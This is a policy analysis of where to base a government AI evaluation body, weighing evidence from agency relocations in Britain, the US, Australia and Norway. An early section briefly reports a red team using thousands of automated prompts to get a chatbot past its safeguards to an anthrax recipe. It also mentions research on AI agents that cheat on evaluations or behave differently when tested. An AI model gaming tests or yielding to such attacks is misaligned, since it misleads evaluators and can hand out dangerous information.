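# Where to Put a Government AI Evaluation Body: Evidence from Agency Relocations

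## What do government AI evaluation bodies do, and where are they based?

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain announced the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and is usually called UK AISI to distinguish it from similarly named institutes. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers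 lurking in AI* (2026).

No location is ideal for a government AI evaluation body. Ministers and their advisers work in the capital, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models most need testing, have their headquarters in San Francisco, and many of the engineers an evaluator would like to hire live nearby. Governments have run AI evaluators for only three years, which is too short a time to learn much from them about location. They have been moving other agencies out of their capitals for far longer, and auditors, reviewers and scholars have recorded the results, so evidence on where to put an AI evaluator has to come mostly from those moves.

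### What the testers do

Government AI evaluation bodies test frontier AI models, the most capable ones at a given time, partly to find out what they can do. UK AISI has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster.

The institute also tests whether a model's safeguards hold. The New York Times described four of its experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot declined, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team, known as a red team because it plays the attacker, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the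 company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Officials need to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, because a model that is able to explain how to make anthrax but declines to may still do so if someone gets past its safeguards.

Testing a model before release requires the developer to provide access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access. It released its findings six days later. After release, a tester can use a model much as a customer would, and it needs no permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone may download. CAISSI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists one such assessment in its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, of GLM-5.2,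 which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A month later the American and British bodies together evaluated Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Commerce Department that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Government evaluation bodies put considerable effort into developing and checking the tests themselves. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it for free. CAISSI has a team that checks whether existing benchmarks measure what their makers intended, and its researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. UK AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it. If this is common, it would cast doubt on most other evaluation results.

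The bodies also have to report their findings to government. Neither can block a release, because UK AISI has no regulatory power and CAISSI works with developers through voluntary agreements. Their findings therefore matter only if officials or companies act on them. One CAISSI team writes reports, briefings and memos for federal officials. *Director AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute's advert for a new head, lists "clear, timely and authoritative advice to Ministers" among the director's main duties. Publishing research is another way to inform officials and companies, but Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped doing so (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That leaves CAISSI more dependent on officials' willingness to listen.

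### Whom they have to reach

Wherever it is based, an evaluation body has to reach the specialists it wants to hire, the policymakers it advises and the AI companies whose models it tests.

The specialists are expensive. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers that closed on 30 September 2026, lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range combines a civil service base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. A senior researcher can therefore earn more than £100,000, the bottom of the director's salary range. These salaries are still a small fraction of what industry pays. The New York Times found that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them called a government "tour of duty". A government that cannot match industry salaries has to attract specialists with its mission,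 early access to unreleased models and, plausibly, a city where they are willing to live.

Policymakers are closer, at least in Britain. UK AISI advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office, and until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Parliament has found access harder, even though the institute and the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee both work beside Parliament Square. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date then offered fell in a recess.

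The companies cooperate voluntarily. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but a company can still refuse access. Later in 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. It is also unclear how much the companies show the testers. The AI Security Institute's *About* claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps the institute sees little beyond the companies' safety methods.

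### CAISSI and UK AISI in late 2026

CAISSI is a research unit that reports to the director of NIST, inside the Department of Commerce. It has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, the work is in person, though other arrangements are possible for "some forms of engagement", and employees must be US citizens. Its six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, and none of them was hiring.

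CAISI gets $10 million a year, which Burke put at about an eighth of the British budget. NIST gives no headcount on its careers page, but the budget sets a rough ceiling of forty people, with nothing left for computing, if each costs $250,000 a year in total (a guess, and probably a low one for this labour market). IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that doing everything the government has asked of the centre would cost up to $84 million, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the tests. That total is close to what Britain already spends.

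UK AISI's annual funding is £66 million, or about $88 million. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026); how much that adds each year depends on the period it covers. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that looks like a count of the technical staff alone. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert from the spring that still used the old name, gave a total of around 250. The June advert for a director gave approximately 200, with over 100 of them technical. The gap between the two official figures could be due to rounding, departures or a different way of counting contractors, so outsiders can safely say only that the institute has 200 to 250 staff.

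The AI Security Institute's main office is in an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square. Recruits may also be able to work from government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol, according to the institute's *Careers*. Staff split their time between home and office, and the director's job advert sets a minimum of 40% in the office. Britain's nationality rules are far looser than America's. The institute can hire almost anybody for technical jobs and sponsor their visa, although some roles require security vetting, which usually calls for at least two years of recent residence in Britain. At least one American leads a team at the institute, but a British researcher cannot take a job at CAISSI. CAISSI's citizenship rule shrinks its pool of candidates wherever it is based.

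Elsewhere, governments mostly chose the capital. The European Union set up its AI Office in 2024 within the European Commission in Brussels. Canada put its institute under the federal industry ministry in Ottawa, and Japan put its own in a public IT agency in Tokyo. South Korea instead opened its institute in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of a state electronics laboratory. Singapore, a city-state, gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University.

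### Sites, reporting lines and moves

A body's site is the city where its staff work, and its reporting line is the official or office it answers to. People often confuse the two because ministers tend to hear from agencies near their offices, but a government can change one without changing the other. Britain changed UK AISI's reporting line in July 2026, when it broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department closest to the Prime Minister (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute continued to offer recruits the same central London base, though its website also still named the old department. The American plan to move three senior CAISSI officials into the White House, described in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), would likewise mainly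 change whom they answer to.

Relocation means moving an existing agency, or most of its posts, to another city. Two measures of its effect on staff are easy to confuse. The acceptance rate is the share of staff told to move who do so, and it depends heavily on who is counted. If an agency of 300 tells 200 people to move and 80 go, the acceptance rate is 40%. The figure falls to 27% if it is measured against the whole agency. It rises to 50% if 40 of the 200 resigned at the first rumour of the move and the agency leaves them out. Attrition is broader and covers everyone who leaves, whether by resignation, retirement, transfer or dismissal. It also occurs in agencies that stay put. CAISSI lost a director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. A relocated agency's losses can therefore be judged only against its usual rate of departures.

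A new body has no staff to lose, so the share of staff who agreed to move in another agency's relocation is of almost no use to its founders. Evidence on how well relocated agencies hired in the new city, and whether ministers still listened to them afterwards, may still apply. Opening a second office, a smaller permanent base in another city alongside the main one, doesn't require anyone to move. The existing AI bodies do have staff who could refuse to relocate, but many of them joined within the past three years for what they regard as a temporary stint, so a move might only bring forward departures that were coming anyway.

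Four relocations supply most of the evidence:

- In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved its Economic Research Service (ERS), which studies farming and food for policymakers, and its National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which funds research, from Washington to the Kansas City area.
- The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which looks after federal land, moved its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, under the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration moved it back.
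- Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) shifted its main base from London to Newport, in south Wales, during the 2000s.
- Australia's pesticides regulator, the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), went from Canberra to Armidale, a small city in New South Wales, after a government order in 2016.

None of these relocated agencies tested AI. ERS is closest to the briefing part of an evaluator's work, since its economists produce research for officials. APVMA is closest to the testing part, since its scientists assess what companies submit before a product goes on sale. But APVMA can also refuse to approve the product, so companies had to keep dealing with the agency wherever it moved, whereas an AI developer can stop sending models to testers it finds inconvenient.

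## Why do governments move agencies out of capital cities?

Governments give four main reasons for moving agencies out of capital cities. They say that offices and staff are cheaper elsewhere, that poorer regions need the jobs, that officials ought to work near the people they serve, and that headquarters have grown too big. Most moves combine two or three of these reasons, and politicians have sometimes had other, unannounced ones. Few governments checked afterwards whether a move had achieved its aims.

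### Saving money

Britain has run dispersal programmes, which are government-wide policies of moving public jobs out of the capital, since the 1960s, and nearly all of them have aimed partly to cut costs. *Well Placed to Deliver?* (Lyons, 2004), a review for the British government, found that a desk in London cost an average of £13,134 a year in 2002, against £7,934 outside London and the South East. Public-sector wages in central London were 26% above the national average. The review estimated that moving 20,000 posts would cost £940 million up front, pay for itself after six years and then save £377 million a year. About £50 million of that annual saving depended on 18,000 people doing the work of the 20,000, a staff cut that a government could attempt without moving anyone.

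The evidence from completed moves was thin. Experian, a consultancy working for Lyons, interviewed senior staff at ten public bodies and seven companies and heard of annual savings of 20 to 30%, but found that few organisations had checked their results rigorously. The Patent Office's move from London to Newport is better documented. The National Audit Office found in 1994 that the office was saving £3.1 million a year on accommodation and £2.9 million on staff. The staff saving was twice what the office had hoped for, mainly because fewer people quit.

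Expected savings can also disappear before a programme is finished. According to Hansard (1973), the record of parliamentary debates, Sir Henry Hardman reviewed 86,000 posts in London and recommended that some 30,000 might leave. When Margaret Thatcher's government took office in 1979, its predecessor's plans would have moved another 21,000 out of London. Ministers calculated that completing the moves would cost more than £250 million by 1983/84, and that the benefits would not begin to offset the costs until well into the 1990s, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Review of Dispersal Programme* (1979), a confidential minute with a draft statement to Parliament. The gap between rents in London and elsewhere had narrowed, and the government planned to shrink the civil service, so it no longer needed new offices. Ministers cancelled most of the remaining moves, and around 10,000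 of the posts Hardman had identified were eventually dispersed.

In the United States, economists disputed whether a move would save money at all. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) required 547 employees of its Economic Research Service and National Institute of Food and Agriculture to relocate in 2019, and forecast a saving of $300 million over 15 years. The Agricultural and Applied Economics Association, which counted the value of the research lost when employees resigned, estimated instead that the move would cost between $83 million and $182 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). An estimate that leaves out such losses will make any move of specialists look better than it is, because their work is valuable and hard to replace.

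A government AI evaluation body would save little by leaving an expensive capital. UK AISI has at most about 250 staff, so at £5,200 a desk, the gap Lyons reported, it would save at most about £1.3 million a year, or perhaps £2.6 million if prices have doubled since 2002. The higher figure is about 4% of the institute's £66 million budget. Cheaper labour probably wouldn't add much, because the institute's technical salaries have to compete with those of AI companies wherever its staff live.

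### A smaller headquarters

Lyons also wanted London to keep only a slim core of officials supporting ministers. Under his programme, the government had moved more than 25,000 posts by March 2010 and reached the original target of 20,000 nearly a year early, according to *Relocation of Public Sector Workers* (Faggio, 2019). But the government counted posts rather than people, so if an official took another job in London and someone in Leeds filled the old post, that counted as a relocation. Ian Southall, a property adviser, put the number of people who had actually moved in the "hundreds rather than thousands" in Public Property UK's *Smith to give clarity on civil service relocations* (2010). Nobody can check this properly because the government kept no central record of who moved.

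In 2010 the government promised to move 15,000 more posts within five years, relying on a new review that forecast savings of £1.1 billion over a decade, according to Civil Service World. The current programme, Places for Growth, began in 2020 with a target of 22,000 posts and reached 23,249 by June 2024. Dunton (2025) reported in *Places for Growth* that in most of these "relocations" no serving official left London, because departments had recruited new people elsewhere. Meanwhile, the civil service in London grew from 91,660 full-time equivalents in 2020 to 100,660 in March 2024. The government wants half of senior officials to work outside London by 2030, but only about a third did by the end of 2024. The think tank Onward (2022) found that 22% of civil servants worked in London in 2021, compared with 23% in 1976.

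Successive governments have added posts outside London without shrinking the headquarters much. That is disappointing if the aim was a smaller Whitehall, but growing in a second city avoids most of the expense and disruption of relocating. Lyons made the same point about new work, which has no staff to move or lease to break, and recommended a strong presumption against London for new government bodies. Two decades later, Britain nevertheless put its new AI institute in London, on Parliament Square.

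### Jobs for other regions

Norway moved agencies mainly to spread state jobs around the country. According to Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, the main parties in Norway's parliament agreed in May 2003 to move eight regulators out of Oslo, despite objections from unions and city politicians. Seven of the regulators, with about 900 employees, moved by 2007. They included the competition, civil aviation and maritime authorities. An official evaluation found only modest effects on regional employment.

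Dale-Olsen and Schøne (2020), in *Can Placement of Governmental Sector Jobs Spur Private Sector Employment and Performance?*, studied a much larger group of 140 Norwegian state workplaces, with over 13,000 workers, that had moved or opened in those years. They found a lasting rise in private employment near the new workplaces. Local wages and company sales also rose at first, but these gains faded.

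Economists expect a new public employer to affect private jobs in two ways. The agency buys services and its staff buy lunches and haircuts, which creates work nearby. It may also bid up wages and rents, which drives out other employers, especially manufacturers that sell at national prices and so can't pass on the cost.

Faggio measured how the Lyons moves affected private employment by dividing Britain into about 218,000 small areas and comparing changes at different distances from the new offices. Every 10 relocated posts brought about 11 private jobs to the immediate area, nearly all in services, but many of these jobs had come from one to three kilometres away. What Works Growth's *Rapid evidence review* (2023) added up the gains and losses within three kilometres and found that 100 relocated posts had produced just 0.9 additional private jobs, because businesses had mostly moved from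 nearby.

The German government's move from Bonn to Berlin in 1999 did better, adding 52 to 56 private jobs per 100 public ones in the same postcode and another 36 nearby, but few cities can expect to receive a national government. Studies of public employment in general found that each extra public job displaced 0.6 to 0.8 private ones in Italy and 0.74 in Germany. *The Potential of Public Employment Reallocation as a Place-Based Policy* (Freitas, 2025) reports an average gain of 0.7 private jobs per public job, but that average covers only the studies that found gains, so it's better read as the result when a move goes well. None of the eight evaluations What Works Growth reviewed considered whether relocation was a cost-effective way to create jobs.

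Newport, which received both the Patent Office and the ONS, shows how little a town may gain beyond the relocated jobs. Experian estimated that the Patent Office had brought no net jobs beyond its own. The think tank Centre for Cities reached a similar conclusion about the ONS, which had moved 1,000 posts there from London in 2005. *Whitehall relocation* (Rutter, 2017) quotes the think tank as finding that the move had "done little for Newport beyond the actual jobs themselves". The ONS's out-of-town campus sustained no local businesses, and because its work was sensitive, it dealt with outsiders less than a Whitehall department does. The ONS replied that it was developing Newport for the long term and had opened a data science campus there, though it was also strengthening its London office.

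A government AI evaluation body would probably resemble the ONS in this respect. It does sensitive work, employs a couple of hundred people and buys much of what it needs, such as computing, from national or foreign suppliers. The best hope for a larger effect would be a cluster of related research. Lyons's summary of French experience described dispersal as particularly beneficial for scientific and technical bodies, such as those in Toulouse, but its sources were the British Embassy in Paris and a French government website, not independent evaluations.

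### Closer to the people served

In July 2019 the US Interior Department announced that it would move most of the Bureau of Land Management's (BLM) headquarters staff out of Washington to bring them closer to the agency's field offices. The plan covered 311 Washington posts, 132 of them already vacant, and moved most to offices across the western states. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BLM had not set measures for judging whether the move was working. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2020) also criticised the agency for leaving the cost of trips back to Washington out of its calculations and for not describing how it chose Grand Junction as its headquarters. After the Biden administration proposed in 2021 to bring the headquarters back, BLM told GAO that it no longer needed to measure the results. BLM's own records therefore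 cannot show whether the move led to better decisions.

USDA said that its move would bring researchers closer to their "stakeholders", the farmers and others who use their work. Some of those stakeholders opposed the move, and 99 academic, statistical, research and producer groups asked Congress in March 2019 to stop it.

Norway's government wanted distance as well as closeness, arguing that regulators outside Oslo would be freer from political control and from the institutions they oversaw. An AI evaluator most directly serves ministers and officials, so closeness to them favours the capital, but a government worried about political pressure on test results might prefer somewhere else.

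### How governments chose what to move

All these results come from agencies that governments chose to move, often for reasons that also affected how the move turned out. Because of this selection problem, the results are a poor guide to what would happen to an agency chosen at random or chosen carefully.

Some of the choices were openly political. In 1979, Thatcher's ministers cancelled most of Hardman's programme but still wanted jobs for Glasgow and Merseyside. They settled on 2,300 posts for Bootle, near Liverpool, because the government had offices there for that many people, without yet deciding which posts would move. They also confirmed that the Overseas Development Administration, which ran foreign aid, would send 650 posts to East Kilbride, near Glasgow. Its minister objected that losing about half its headquarters staff would harm such a small department. His colleagues appreciated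 the difficulty but "felt that the political need was overriding".

In 2016, the Australian government ordered its pesticides regulator, the APVMA, to move from Canberra to Armidale. The government's own cost-benefit analysis found no strategic or other benefit in the move and concluded that Armidale would gain less than Canberra lost. The regulator advised against moving and said it would prefer Toowoomba if it had to go. Barnaby Joyce, the Deputy Prime Minister, chose Armidale, which was in his own constituency. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, a Senate committee with an opposition chair could find "only one obvious driver", political self-interest. The government defended the move as decentralisation, and the Finance Minister promised a "more structured process for assessment" in future.

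Critics of the 2019 USDA move suspected that it was meant to get rid of staff. Mick Mulvaney, then the acting White House chief of staff, called the relocations "a wonderful way to streamline government", and USDA's next budget request proposed 41% fewer staff at ERS than in 2018. The department, however, gave recruitment, rent and closeness to farmers as its reasons. It invited bids, receiving 136 from 35 states, and had more than 150 recruitments under way by March 2020. Officials may well have had different motives, but any who welcomed resignations had little reason to offer the flexibility or money that might have persuaded people to stay.

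British programmes have the opposite bias, towards moving junior and operational posts. The first modern one, in 1963, considered only teams that had little contact with ministers. When Lyons asked departments what they could move, they mostly offered junior, operational posts and kept their policy staff in London. He summarised some of their answers as "it's policy, so has to be in London". About 70% of the posts that left between 1989 and 1993 were in the two most junior administrative grades. Savings and easy recruitment in that group are weak evidence about what would happen if a team of machine-learning researchers moved.

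Economists face a similar difficulty with destinations, because a town that won an office might already have been growing. Faggio could not find out why some British towns had received posts and others hadn't, so she compared neighbouring areas instead. Bavaria, which has relocated around 3,000 jobs from Munich since 2015, used quantitative criteria to choose its towns. This allowed Freitas (2025), in *The Effect of Public Sector Relocations on Regional Development in Germany*, to match those towns with similar ones in other German states. He found 1.08 additional private jobs for each public job moved.

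The British savings probably overstate what relocating an AI evaluator would save, and the staff losses at ERS and APVMA may overstate what it would lose if the government wants to keep its experts. Averaging the two sets of figures wouldn't help, because nobody knows the size of either bias. A forecaster has to know why the government wants the move. If the US government relocated its AI evaluation centre to shrink it, ERS would be a good guide. If it moved more of the centre's posts to San Francisco to be near the engineers it hopes to hire, the losses would probably be lower, though none of these programmes moved an agency for that reason.

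## How many staff leave when an agency moves?

When an agency moves to another city, most of its specialists leave the agency. In the four relocations that supply most of the evidence, between 5% and 50% of the staff told to move agreed to go, and the 50% figure fell to 23% when auditors checked again. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the agencies, but much of it comes from differences in what was counted.

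An acceptance rate should measure how many staff moved, but agencies usually have the number who said yes by a deadline, which is easier to collect and makes the move look better. For ERS and NIFA, WGBH's *Future of key farming research uncertain* (2019) gives USDA's tally from July 2019, the day after staff had to answer. At ERS, 72 people accepted and 99 refused or did not reply. At NIFA, 73 accepted and 151 did not. USDA expected the numbers to change until the move took effect in September, according to The Fence Post's *Fewer than half ERS, NIFA employees plan to move to Kansas City*.

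| Agency and move | Staff told to move | Accepted or moved | Share | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, London to Newport | about 1,000 | 101 moved | 10% | 2000s | reported total |
| APVMA, Canberra to Armidale | 170 | 8 accepted | 5% | November 2018 | reported total |
| ERS, Washington to Kansas City | 171 | 72 accepted | 42% | July 2019 | WGBH |
| NIFA, Washington to Kansas City | 224 | 73 accepted | 33% | July 2019 | WGBH |
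| BLM, Washington to western states | 179 | 90 accepted | 50% | January 2020 | GAO |
| BLM, same move, later count | 176 | 41 accepted | 23% | May 2021 | GAO |

The ONS and APVMA rows show only totals, and the APVMA total dates from when the move was still under way. The American figures are detailed enough to break down.

USDA set out to move 547 posts in 2019. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) lists 253 of the 329 posts at ERS and 294 of the 315 at NIFA. Only 395 people were there to accept or decline in July 2019, so about 150 of the posts were probably vacant by then. Across both agencies, 37% of those people accepted, equivalent to 27% of the posts.

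### Counting BLM's losses

The figures for BLM's move west vary even more. GAO reported in March 2020 that half the staff had agreed to move, and in November 2021 that 23% had. Press reports said the agency had lost 87%.

The 87% figure is 287 of the 328 headquarters posts that BLM moved or handed to state offices, since 41 people stayed with their posts. But 134 of those 287 posts were empty before the agency announced the move, 17 were already in state offices and only changed duties, and one was awaiting paperwork. The remaining 135 were people who left. They made up 77% of the 176 people who had to choose whether to stay with their posts, which is still a heavy loss.

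The two totals, 179 and 176, are nearly the same, so they don't explain the gap between 50% and 23%. Timing probably accounts for most of it. BLM sent out its letters on 12 November 2019, gave staff 30 days to answer, and gave those who accepted another 90 days to report to the new office. The earlier count comes from a BLM document dated 23 January 2020, when 90 people had accepted but few had yet been required to report. The later count runs to May 2021. Probably about half of those who accepted changed their minds, found other work or left soon after arriving. Consistent with this, headquarters vacancies rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020, when those who had accepted were due at their new offices. Some of the difference may be reclassification, since eight staff in the earlier count fell into neither column.

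A staff count taken at the deadline can be about twice the number who end up staying. The later figure is more useful for planning a move, but agencies rarely publish it.

### How many would have left anyway?

GAO's staffing figures for ERS and NIFA allow a rough estimate of their usual turnover. Each agency had more than 300 permanent full-time staff at the end of September 2016. Two years later ERS had 273, of whom 16% had joined since then. At least 70 of the original staff must therefore have left, or about 12% a year. The same calculation gives about 11% a year for NIFA. These years were not quite ordinary, because the Trump administration froze federal hiring in early 2017 and USDA announced the relocation a few weeks before the period ended, but they provide a usable baseline.

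In fiscal 2019, the year of the move, an estimated 121 people (44% of staff) left ERS and 157 (55%) left NIFA, around four and five times the usual rate, respectively. GAO's figures are estimates because slow data entry made it unclear when some people transferred elsewhere in USDA. Those people left their agency but stayed in government.

The losses look worse over a longer period. At the end of fiscal 2021 each agency had 246 permanent staff, and 66% at ERS and 79% at NIFA had been there for two years or less. That leaves about 84 people at ERS and 52 at NIFA who could have worked there before the move. So at least 69% of ERS's 2018 staff and 82% of NIFA's left within three years, whereas ordinary turnover would have removed about a third. The 85% figure in press accounts, including Farm Policy News' *76% of USDA Researchers Tell Union They Won’t Relocate*, may be too high for ERS but is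 close for NIFA. NIFA may have lost more partly because it kept only 21 posts in Washington, while ERS kept 76.

If BLM's headquarters also lost about 12% of its staff in a normal year, which is a guess, nearly 40 of its 176 people would have left by May 2021 even without the move. The relocation would then account for about 100 of the 135 departures.

### Who leaves, and why

When an agency moves, the employees with the best alternatives in the old city have the least reason to go with it. A former senior USDA official quoted in NOTUS's *USDA Workers Don’t Plan to Stay on the Job as Offices Relocate* predicted that the department's most skilled and longest-serving staff would leave first. "If you don’t have options, you’re more likely to take the move," the official said. In 2025 the department expected fewer refusals than in 2019 because laid-off federal workers were struggling to find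 jobs, according to Federal News Network's *USDA expects fewer employees will refuse relocation* (2025).

Family ties also keep people from moving. The Packer's *Farm Agency Staff Warn Trade, Research, Aid Programs at Risk* quotes a union president who listed childcare, ageing parents and spouses' jobs among the reasons for refusing. Employees gave NOTUS similar reasons and also mentioned the homes they owned. A partner's career is perhaps the hardest of these for an employer to address, because a relocation payment does not find the partner a job.

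Older staff can retire instead of moving, and USDA made this easier in 2019 by offering early retirement and buy-outs alongside the move. The share of staff aged 40 or over fell from 81% to 67% at ERS between 2018 and 2021, and from 75% to 58% at NIFA. Those figures reflect both departures and new hires, so they can't show that older staff were more likely to refuse to move. The same problem affects the sharpest change GAO recorded, the fall in Black employees from 47% to 19% of NIFA's workforce. NIFA had 134 Black employees in 2018 and 47 in 2021, so at least 65% of them left. But at least 82% of all NIFA staff left, so the fall in share is probably due in large part to whom NIFA hired in Kansas City.

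Managers can also decide which staff are asked to move. In the current round of USDA moves, several agencies are sending senior staff first. Government Executive's *As USDA relocation deadlines near, employees say questions remain unanswered* (2026) cites Chearice Vaughn, a union leader in the Rural Development mission area, on a group of about 45 colleagues with relocation letters for Dallas. By her count, 90% were over 40, 72% were women and half had an approved disability or medical accommodation. Few people in a group like that would accept, whatever the terms.

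Short deadlines are often blamed for the departures, and they can't have helped. BLM's staff had 30 days to decide whether to move. Staff at ERS and NIFA learned in August 2018 that they would be moving, but USDA did not name the city until June 2019, and the move took effect on 30 September. In June 2026 USDA's food inspection agency told staff to decide by the end of the month. A NIFA employee said that colleagues had asked whether to sell their houses while a lawsuit against the move was pending, and that managers told them to treat it as "business as usual".

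The APVMA's move to Armidale is the main reason to doubt that more notice would keep staff from leaving. Staff heard about the move in 2016, and two years later only 8 of 170 had agreed to go. Notice gives people time to look for another job as well as to arrange a move, and Canberra, with its many government employers, was a good place to look.

A government AI evaluation body could easily lose its specialists to outside offers, since they could earn far more at a company. If UK AISI's 200-odd staff left at the same rate as BLM's, fewer than 50 would remain 22 months after the announcement. This estimate could be too pessimistic for a move to a city that staff like and where their partners can find work, which none of the four relocations offered.

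### What reduced the losses

Offering money has not clearly reduced staff losses. In 2018 Congress provided $6 million for NIFA's relocation, which USDA spent on both moving expenses and buy-outs that paid staff to leave. USDA did not vary the offer between groups, so it is unclear how many more would have refused to move without the payments. Both agencies still lost over half their staff, so the payments at most limited the losses.

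Relocation payments are also expensive. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, expected to spend $42 million moving about 250 employees, or about $166,000 each, according to Federal News Network. At that price, moving 40 people would take two-thirds of the American AI evaluation body's $10 million annual budget. USDA now pays a lump sum towards moving costs. Its unions say this is less generous than the 2019 terms and could leave some staff thousands of dollars out of pocket.

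Stephen Vaden, the department's deputy secretary, predicted in 2025 that lower living costs would help to keep staff (Government Executive, 2025), but ERS and NIFA had also moved to a cheaper city in 2019.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, expected to lose a far smaller share of its staff than BLM or NIFA lost. It had to leave London because of Brexit and moved to Amsterdam in early 2019. In August 2018 it said it expected to lose about 30% of its staff, which is still high by ordinary standards. The agency had asked staff which of the candidate cities they would accept, and published the answers before governments voted. Amsterdam was among the most popular. Many of the staff had also already moved countries to work at the agency, and had few similar employers to choose from. A forecast made before the move is weaker evidence than a later headcount,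 and the BLM figures show that such numbers can change.

Some USDA agencies have avoided the problem by not moving people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service told staff they could stay and that it would hire at the new locations instead. The Forest Service found some regional employees in Portland, Oregon, desks within 50 miles of their old ones. The food assistance agency agreed with its union to keep eligible staff from its Virginia headquarters in the Washington region until 2029. The stated reason was workforce stability.

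### The USDA reorganisation of 2025–26

In July 2025 USDA announced a much larger version of its 2019 move. About 4,600 of its roughly 71,000 employees worked in the Washington area, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department wanted no more than 2,000 to remain. At least 2,600 would go to five hubs in Raleigh, Kansas City, Indianapolis, Fort Collins and Salt Lake City. In spring 2026 all eight of the department's mission areas, or groups of related agencies, announced their plans. The Forest Service would move its headquarters to Salt Lake City. The Foreign Agricultural Service, which works with embassies and the State Department, sent about a third of its Washington civil servants letters about moving to Kansas City. ERS and NIFA, which had moved their headquarters back to Washington under President Biden but kept their Kansas City offices, would move staff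 west again.

The department gave the same reason as in 2019, closeness to farmers. About 90% of its staff already worked outside the Washington area.

Leaders of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) gave conflicting accounts of how many people would leave. In a television interview, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins gave a "best guess" that 50 to 70% of the Washington staff would move (E&E News, *USDA chief says potentially half of its DC staff may not relocate*). An internal plan from April 2025, which emerged in a lawsuit, said that a "significant number" would not move and proposed cutting the whole workforce by at least 23%. Mary Pletcher Rice, a senior USDA official, told the court in July 2026 that this plan was out of date. The department now forecast a modest increase in staff and planned to hire nearly 16,000 people in the fiscal year to "offset expected attrition". However,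 *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reported that the department had not studied how many people the moves themselves would drive out.

By 28 August USDA had sent 725 of about 2,500 expected relocation letters and said that 64% of recipients had accepted. If accurate, that is far higher than the 37% of July 2019. Employees called the figure inflated in Government Executive's *USDA employees dispute ‘inflated’ claim* (2026), and their reasons are persuasive. Staff had to accept before they could ask for a hardship or medical exemption. Those who refused faced removal, while those who accepted kept their salary and gained time to find another job or wait for a court to step in. USDA also said in its guidance that anyone who accepted and later changed their mind would keep the same legal entitlements as if they had refused at the start.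 If acceptances shrink as BLM's did, the 64% will fall to about 30%.

The unions' polls, by contrast, probably overstate how many staff will leave. The share unwilling to move was lowest in Vaughn's group, at 64%. It was 76% among ERS and NIFA's union members and more than 80% among food assistance staff, but Federal News Network's *USDA relocation of food assistance employees will lead to major staffing losses* (2026) notes that only about a third of that workforce answered. People who are angry about a move are more likely to fill in a survey about it, and they can say they will resign without having to do so. The Forest Service poll is the weakest evidence. Only 7% of its 3,000 respondents said they would move, and a union president warned that 93% of 6,500 staff might leave. Those 6,500 had received notices that they might be affected, but the agency's chief said it was asking only about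 500 to move.

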